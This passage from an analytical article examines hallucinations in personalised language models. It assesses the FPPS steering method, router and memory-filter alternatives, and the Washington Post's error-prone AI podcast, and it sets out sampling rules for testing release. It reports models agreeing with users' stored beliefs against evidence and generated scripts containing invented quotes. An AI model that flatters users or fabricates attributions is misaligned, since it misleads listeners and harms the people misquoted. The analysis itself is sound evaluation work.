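- FPPS-S, the soft version, always nudges the state, to h(x, u) + γ(p̂ − 0.5)s. The constant γ sets the strength. The vector s is the average state for factual questions answered correctly without history, minus the average for personal questions answered correctly only with it.
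- FPPS-M, the mixed version, removes the shift when p̂ is at or above τ and applies the soft nudge when it is below.

When the prompt included a profile summary, the settings for Llama 3.1 8B were γ = 3, with τ = 0.25 for the hard version and τ = 0.5 for the mixed version. The table applies these settings to three possible probe outputs.

| Probe output p̂ | FPPS-H | FPPS-S | FPPS-M |
|---|---|---|---|
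| 0.2 | No change | Add −0.9s | Add −0.9s |
| 0.4 | Remove the shift | Add −0.3s | Add −0.3s |
| 0.9 | Remove the shift | Add 1.2s | Remove the shift |

A negative multiple of s pushes the state towards the user's history. With these settings, the mixed version therefore removes the effect of history from the questions that the probe flags, strengthens it for all the others, and never pushes an answer towards the facts.

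By definition, h(x, u) − v_u equals h(x), so when FPPS-H removes the shift, it replaces the state with the one the model would have had without the history. To compute that state, the system also has to process the question without the history.

### Almost all of the gain comes from removing history

Sun and colleagues tested three open models with four ways of adding user history. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, given a profile summary and one past chat in its prompt. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged whether each response contained the correct answer.

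| Method | Factual score | Personal score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile summary alone | 17.2 | 47.2 | 32.2 |
| With FPPS-H | 80.8 | 37.6 | 59.2 |
| With FPPS-S | 20.8 | 48.4 | 34.6 |
| With FPPS-M | 75.2 | 46.4 | 60.8 |

The hard version raised the factual score by 63.6 points but lowered the personal score by 9.6. The mixed version kept almost all of the personal score, but its factual score was 5.6 points lower than the hard version's. The two versions' averages are too close to rank, because each score comes from only 250 questions and a factual score of 80.8 has a margin of error of about 5 points.

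The soft version raised the factual score by less than 6 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and personalisation method, and by 22.4 points in the other. The hard version scored between 75.1 and 85.6 in 11 combinations and 58.0 in the other. Turning history off therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the steering vector s contributes little.

Sun and colleagues argue that the mixed version needs both the probe and the vector, because replacing either with a random one made it worse. For Llama with the profile summary, the average fell from 60.8 to 17.2 with a random probe and to 42.4 with a random vector. But a random vector can damage an answer that would have been fine with no vector. FPPS-H, which doesn't use the vector, averaged 59.2.

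### Longer histories and simulated tutoring

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues varied how much of the user's history a retrieval system could put in the prompt. Without FPPS, factual scores fell in all three models as the share of history grew. With FPPS-M, they stayed nearly level, which would happen if the probe flagged most factual questions, because the system would then discard the effect of the history whatever its length. The decline without FPPS is more informative and suggests that developers should limit how much history reaches the model. However, the experiment did not test unrelated text of the same length, so the decline may be due to longer prompts rather than user information.

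They also simulated tutoring, to see whether errors would spread to someone learning from a personalised model. Two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, played a middle-school student, and four larger models played the tutor. The researchers removed questions that the student could already answer and sampled 100 of the rest. The student asked follow-up questions until it had no more, then used the conversation to answer the original question.

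Students with personalised tutors were an average of 10.5% less accurate across the eight student-tutor pairs (p = 0.016). Adding FPPS-M to the personalised tutors raised accuracy by an average of 7.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

The tutors also had different instructions. The ordinary tutor's prompt described it as "helpful and factual" and told it to answer in detail, step by step, as if teaching a beginner. The personalised tutor's prompt told it to answer concisely, based on the relevant chat history. A student would probably learn less from a short answer even if every word were true, so the 10.5% drop does not isolate the harm from user history. The students were also models, whereas a human student might notice a strange answer or look it up.

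### What the prompts told the model to do

The same problem affects the main results. The following objections are based on an analysis of the published prompts and scores, and Sun and colleagues do not test them.

All four personalisation prompts instructed the model to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, but the history did not contain the answers to the factual questions. A model that followed the instruction could reply that the chats contain nothing about Italian directors, and the judge would mark this as wrong. The factual score therefore does not distinguish false claims from failures to answer, although only false claims are hallucinations.

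A comparison with PERG, the test by Okite and colleagues, suggests how much the instruction to answer from the user information might matter. If Llama's accuracy without history is close to the 80.8 that FPPS-H restored, the profile summary spoiled at least 79% of the answers that would have been correct (63.6 of every 80.8). In PERG, the same model's breakage rate was 16.8% when the prompt contained a preference about how to answer. PFQABench's longer and more misleading user information could explain some of the gap, but the instruction could also explain much of it.

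Small changes in wording can have effects this large. In *Memory vs. Context?*, rephrasing the question alone changed, by up to 95 percentage points, how often models gave the answer they had memorised instead of the one in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the errors come from entangled representations rather than surface effects of the prompt. Their measurements cannot separate the two, because an instruction also works by changing the model's hidden states. If the run without history also omits the instruction, v_u contains the effects of both the history and the instruction, and FPPS-H removes both. The tutoring result has the same weakness, since FPPS-M might help partly by undoing the instruction to be concise.

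A better test would use the same histories with an instruction such as "use the chat history only where it is relevant" and count false answers and refusals separately. If the factual score stayed near 17, user history would be the more likely cause. If it rose close to 80, a developer could fix most of the problem by changing the instruction.

### What the probe may have learned

The probe's two classes differ in dataset and subject matter, as well as in whether history does harm. The harmful examples all come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and their questions are about films, places and public figures. The helpful examples all come from LongMemEval, and their questions are about the user, so many probably contain the words "I" or "my".

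A probe could tell these groups apart perfectly by recognising the type of question, without detecting any distortion. Its high accuracy in late layers would then show only that those layers represent what a question is about. The probe would still do well on the test set, because that set comes from the same two sources.

The scores fit this explanation. With FPPS-H, Llama's factual score was 80.8 whether the method used profile summaries, retrieved chats or a summary updated as the history grows. Without FPPS, the three scores were 17.2, 8.8 and 17.6. If the probe flagged almost every factual question, the model would answer them all as though it had no history, and the form of the history would make no difference. The match could still be a coincidence, and the fourth method scored lower, at 75.1.

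Training and testing the probe only on factual questions would settle the matter. The probe would have to separate questions the model got wrong because of the user's history from those it still answered correctly. If it succeeded, it would be detecting something about the harm caused by that history that the type of question does not reveal.

### Would a simple router do as well?

If FPPS mainly recognises factual questions and turns history off for them, a router could do the same without changing the model's internal state. A router is a classifier that runs before the main model and would pass on factual questions without user history and personal questions with it. Sun and colleagues do not compare FPPS with such a router, and their main results have no row for the models without history.

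Their scores allow a rough estimate. Suppose Llama's factual score without history is 80.8 and that it can answer no personal questions without history. A perfect router would then score 80.8 on factual questions and 47.2 on personal ones, for an average of 64.0. If the router misclassified a share e of each kind of question, the average would be

64.0 − 55.4e.

This equals FPPS-M's 60.8 when e is about 0.058, so a router that sorted at least 95% of the questions correctly should do at least as well as FPPS-M on this benchmark. That seems achievable because the two kinds of question are so different.

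Both approaches would do poorly on questions that need both personal and general facts, such as which painkiller is safe for a user who takes warfarin. A router that classifies this as a factual question would withhold the warfarin entry, and FPPS-H would remove the entry's effect if the probe flagged the question. PFQABench has no category for such questions, where a more selective correction would be most useful.

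### Filtering and steering in other 2026 studies

*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz et al., 2026) compared a kind of router with steering, but did not test FPPS. It ran Llama 3.1 8B and three other small open models on MemSyco-Bench, which tests whether stored memories make a model agree with the user against the evidence. The router used another language model to classify each memory and the kind of information the question needed. It then kept the memory, dropped it or added a note, for example that the memory records a belief rather than an established fact.

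The steering vector came from 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. Subtracting the vector from the hidden state should make the model less likely to agree.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 35.8% | 44.0% |
| Router and steering | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| All memories removed | – | 13.5% |

The 4.5-point reduction from steering was not statistically significant with any of the three judge models. Across 600 comparisons, steering against sycophancy never produced a significant reduction after correction for the number of tests. Strong steering also made some models produce unusable text. By contrast, the router reduced sycophancy on questions of objective fact in all four models, and the reduction was significant in 11 of 12 model-judge pairs.

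These results favour filtering but do not rule out FPPS-H, because subtracting one fixed vector is closer to the soft version, which also did little. The router had a serious weakness too. When a memory contradicted evidence in the prompt, Llama still followed the memory in 70% to 92% of cases, depending on the judge, and the other three models did so in at least 80%. The same conflict arises when a summariser's user profile contains a false belief about the article.

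In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) combine a filter with steering. They study correct memories that a model ignores or applies to the wrong subject. For example, a note that one musician plays the violin may lead a model to say that another musician plays it. Similarly, a user's click history can lead a model to name the wrong golfer in a headline.

One method gives each memory a gate and two vectors. The gate compares the question with the model's internal representation of the memory's subject. If they match, the method adds a vector that encourages the model to use the memory. Otherwise, it adds a vector trained to make the model answer as it would without the memory.

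With the note always in the prompt, Qwen3-8B applied it to the wrong subject in 39.2% of questions about similar subjects. The method cut this to 7.5% and raised correct use of the note on relevant questions from 88.2% to 96.7%. A single vector that always encouraged use of the prompt raised the misuse rate to 43.5%, so the results depend on when the model is steered as well as on the vector.

Filtering again accounted for most of the protection when the model had to search a store of 300 notes. With ordinary search, the model kept 64.9% of the correct answers it had given to questions about other subjects. Hiding notes that failed the gate raised this to 96.9%, and adding the steering vectors left it unchanged. Steering did increase the rate at which the model used relevant notes, from 82.2% to 89.3%.

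The notes were invented changes to facts about people and things, which are much tidier than a user's chats. On LongMemEval, the source of PFQABench's histories, Zhao and Wu found no gain from steering because their gate excluded relevant facts. Writing each memory also takes about half a minute of computation.

Steering is also a poor replacement for written memories. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) stored what a user had said as a change to the model's activations. According to Zhao and Wu, models could use the stored facts properly at most 15% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% when the facts were in the prompt.

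### Who can use FPPS

FPPS requires access to a model's hidden states, both to train the probe and to change the states during generation. Developers who run an open model have this access, but those who use a commercial model through an ordinary API do not. The company that runs the commercial model could build in a similar correction. A router or a memory filter works with either kind of model.

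No independent replication of FPPS seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The published results cover only three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the best settings for the two Qwen models differed between personalisation methods. A developer considering FPPS should therefore first compare it with the same model without history, with a more careful instruction and with a simple router. FPPS is worth the extra access and computation only if it beats all three on questions like those the product will receive.

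## Deciding whether a personalised system is fit for release

None of these methods removes every error, so someone has to decide whether a personalised system is accurate enough to release. *The Washington Post* made that decision in December 2025 about Your Personal Podcast, an AI-generated news programme in its mobile app. It released the programme even though its testers had rejected most of the scripts.

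### What listeners could choose

Each episode combined about four top stories, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. The system chose them using the listener's reading and listening history and the topics they followed. Two AI hosts discussed each story for less than two minutes. Listeners could also choose the topics, the pair of hosts and an episode length of four to eight minutes.

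*Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025) reports that the system used one language model to turn a Post article into a short script and a second to check the script for accuracy. In The Rebooting Show's *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*, recorded before the launch, chief technology officer Vineet Khosla said the personalisation model combined a listener's interests with what was happening in the world.

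These descriptions suggest that user history helped to choose the stories, but they don't show whether the model that wrote the scripts also received it. If it didn't, a name from a listener's history could not have entered a script the way Tiger Woods's name entered the golf headline.

### Three rounds of failed tests

Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, reports on the Post's internal tests, in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, because the Post wanted the fullest possible list of problems.

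That rule is useful for finding problems, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate of how often scripts contained false statements. A script with an awkward phrase that worried a tester counted the same as one with an invented quote. A third label for doubtful scripts would have separated these cases. Still, if only one failed script in 20 contained a serious error, that would be 3% to 4% of all scripts.

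The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product review team still recommended releasing the podcast with a label warning of errors, and said it would keep working with the newsroom on the problems. The Post launched it as a public beta on 10 December.

Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours, staff had found mistakes ranging from mispronunciations to invented and misattributed quotes. Some episodes also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. If the second model checked these scripts as intended, it missed the errors.

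### Editors against the product team

Some people in the newsroom told Tani that a human journalist could lose their job for such mistakes, and one editor wanted the Post to withdraw the tool immediately. The newsroom staff's union told Chappell that the paper corrects errors in its articles, and asked why the Post would support technology held to a lower standard. Mediaite's *Washington Post Staffers Slam Error-Laden AI Podcast Launch* quotes an employee who covers a subject prone to lawsuits and objected that the product attributed to people things they had not said, while journalists faced the consequences.

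Some of the product team saw the errors as a normal part of testing a new feature. A Post spokesperson told TheWrap that products leave beta only if they prove successful for customers (*Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*). Khosla had described the same disagreement on The Rebooting Show, saying that technology companies expect small errors when they experiment, whereas news organisations, used to the permanence of print, often treat them as disasters.

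The beta argument is reasonable for a mispronounced name, which listeners can notice and which does little harm. It is much weaker for an invented quote, because listeners cannot tell from listening that it is false, and the person misquoted never agreed to take part in a test. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, told Digiday that the team would monitor how often people returned and engaged. Those measures would not reveal invented quotes, because listeners who believe them may well keep returning.

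The app advised listeners to check the podcast against its sources. But people often listen while doing something else, and checking an episode means reading about four articles.

### The podcast in 2026

The Post kept the podcast running after the complaints. In early 2026 the newspaper laid off more than a third of its employees, nearly eliminated its audio department and cancelled its main news podcast, as Podnews reported in *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* says the cuts ended the AI podcast too, but gives no source for this.

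The AI podcast probably survived the layoffs. In May 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review wrote in its summary of an interview with Khosla, *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), that the Post "is experimenting with personalized AI podcasts". McQuarrie (2026), in *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences*, described the product as available in June, but relied on the Post's help page and Digiday's launch report. It is unclear whether the podcast ever left beta or became more accurate.

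### The comparison the Post needed

The reported tests did not compare personalised scripts with unpersonalised ones, so the case is not evidence that user information made the scripts less accurate. The errors may have come from summarisation alone.

The Post could have settled whether using a listener's history affected errors in the scripts by scripting each article with and without a real listener's history. It could have kept the hosts and length the same and had editors mark the errors in both versions. If the model that wrote the scripts never received the history, the history could not have affected its errors.

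Two other parts of the product could also have affected accuracy, and each needs its own comparison:

| Compare | With | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written with a listener's history | Scripts of the same articles without it | User history changes what the model writes |
| Articles chosen from listeners' histories | Articles chosen by editors, all scripted without history | Personalised selection favours articles that are harder to summarise |
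| A conversation between two hosts | A plain summary of the same article | The format encourages errors, such as added commentary |

### Why an editor cannot approve every version

Khosla argues in Arc XP's *How The Washington Post Is Reinventing Media for an AI-First, Audience-Driven Future* (2026) that one article for 100 million people no longer works. But with a single article, one editor can approve exactly what everyone will read. If an error gets through, any reader can report it, others can confirm it, and one correction can fix it for everybody.

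A listener who reports a false quote in a personalised episode may be the only person who heard it. An editor who opens the app to check will get a different episode, and the listener's own episode may have changed since they heard it. Two listeners are also unlikely to notice that their versions disagree, because neither hears the other's.

The amount of text to review depends on whether the system personalises the choice of stories or their wording. Suppose the Post has 20 suitable stories one day and each episode uses four. There are 4,845 possible selections, but if every listener hears the same script for a given story, an editor has only 20 scripts to approve. If the model instead rewrites each story for each listener, 100,000 listeners could receive 400,000 different scripts.

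A publisher can therefore make review practical by personalising only the selection and order of approved scripts. This rules out useful changes, such as extra background for someone new to a subject. A listener could also still miss an important story, a worry that Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism raised with Tani. Editors can reduce that risk by requiring certain stories in every episode.

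### Setting limits before the test

If a product does rewrite text for each user, the developer has to judge it from a sample. Setting the error limits before anyone sees the results makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. One failure rate for all errors is not enough, because an invented quote and a mispronounced name do very different amounts of harm. For a news podcast, the limits might be:

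| Severity | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An invented quote, or an accusation against the wrong person | Below 1% of scripts |
| Moderate | A wrong date in the background, or a missing fact that every listener should receive | Below 5% |
| Minor | A mispronounced name, or a clumsy link between stories | Below 15% |

These numbers are illustrative, and 1% is lenient for serious errors in a daily product. If errors occur independently in 1% of scripts, about 4% of four-story episodes will contain at least one. Someone who listens every day for 30 days has a 70% chance of hearing at least one.

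The errors that user information adds need a separate limit. Suppose 0.2% of scripts contain a serious error without user information and 0.8% do with it. The personalised version meets the 1% limit, but personalisation has quadrupled the number of serious errors. Measuring both also tells the developer what to do about a failure:

| Serious errors without user information | Serious errors that user information adds | Decision |
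|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | Within the limit | Release the personalised version if its total is also within the limit |
| Within the limit | Over the limit | Release only the unpersonalised version |
| Over the limit | Any number | Fix the basic summariser first |

The Post's tests could not show which of these rows applied.

### How many texts to check

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability of finding none in n randomly chosen texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs enough texts that a clean result would have a probability of no more than 5% if the rate were exactly 1%:

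0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 texts, or about 300, with no serious errors. A useful shortcut is that after n clean texts, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the developer decides in advance to tolerate a few errors, the sample has to be larger:

| Serious errors allowed | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The smallest test requires the least checking, but it often rejects good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 299 texts without an error, and about a 46% chance of passing the test that allows up to three errors in 773 texts.

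The developer has to choose one row and keep to it. Checking another 174 texts and switching to the second row after finding one error in the first 299 would raise the chance of passing a system with a 1% error rate from 5% to about 7.6%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the developer needs 373 clean texts. An automatic claim check can help reviewers find errors, but a text that only the checker has passed does not count as clean. The sample should also cover many articles and days, since scripts based on the same article may share mistakes.

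The same calculation works for paired runs. If none of 299 pairs has a serious error that appears only in the personalised text, the developer can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1% of pairs.

Each time the developer changes the prompt or model, the new version has to be tested on a new sample. The texts that revealed the old problems are no longer a fair test, since the developer has adjusted the system to handle them. A developer who plans to fix problems gradually after launch therefore has to budget for repeated testing.

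### Sampling different kinds of user

An average can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. Suppose a system has six equally large groups of users. Five groups have no serious errors in their texts, and the sixth has them in 5% of its texts. The overall rate is 0.83%, which is within the limit. If a developer samples 50 texts from each group, there is an 8% chance that the sixth group's sample will contain no serious errors.

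To show that the rate is below 1% in every group, the developer needs about 300 clean texts from each. If that costs too much, the groups most likely to cause errors should come first. For a news product, these might include:

- people who read about one person or team almost exclusively
- people with a long history that has little to do with the day's news
- new users with almost no history
- people whose stored information includes a false belief about a current story.

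The developer should report these groups separately and weight them by their real size when estimating the overall rate.

### Limiting the harm after release

A sample of 300 texts will probably miss errors that occur once in 10,000 texts, and a popular product will produce them every day. The developer can therefore release the product to staff first, then to a small share of users, and keep checking random samples as the share grows.

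The system also needs an unpersonalised version of the text to fall back on, ideally one that an editor has approved. It can send this version when a claim check rejects the personalised text, and the developer can switch all users to it if errors exceed a limit. The unpersonalised version must also meet the error limits. If the Post's errors came from summarisation alone, an unpersonalised AI script would have had the same problems, and the safe alternative would have been the original article.

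To investigate a complaint, an editor needs a stored copy of the text the user received, because running the system again may produce something different. The editor also needs the version of the article, the user information, the prompt, the model version and the checker's verdict. These records can reveal a person's health worries or politics, so the developer should restrict who can see them and delete them once the period for complaints has passed.

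Users need a way to report an error from within the text or episode, and a named person has to be responsible for acting on the report. Suppose a listener reports that a script has Councillor Reed opposing the closure of the Marsh Lane pool when, according to the article, Reed proposed it. The editor can confirm the error from the stored copy, search every script based on that article for the same mistake, and send a correction to everyone who received a script containing it. If the newsroom corrects the article, the developer has to run the same search, because people who only heard the podcast will not see a correction on the website.
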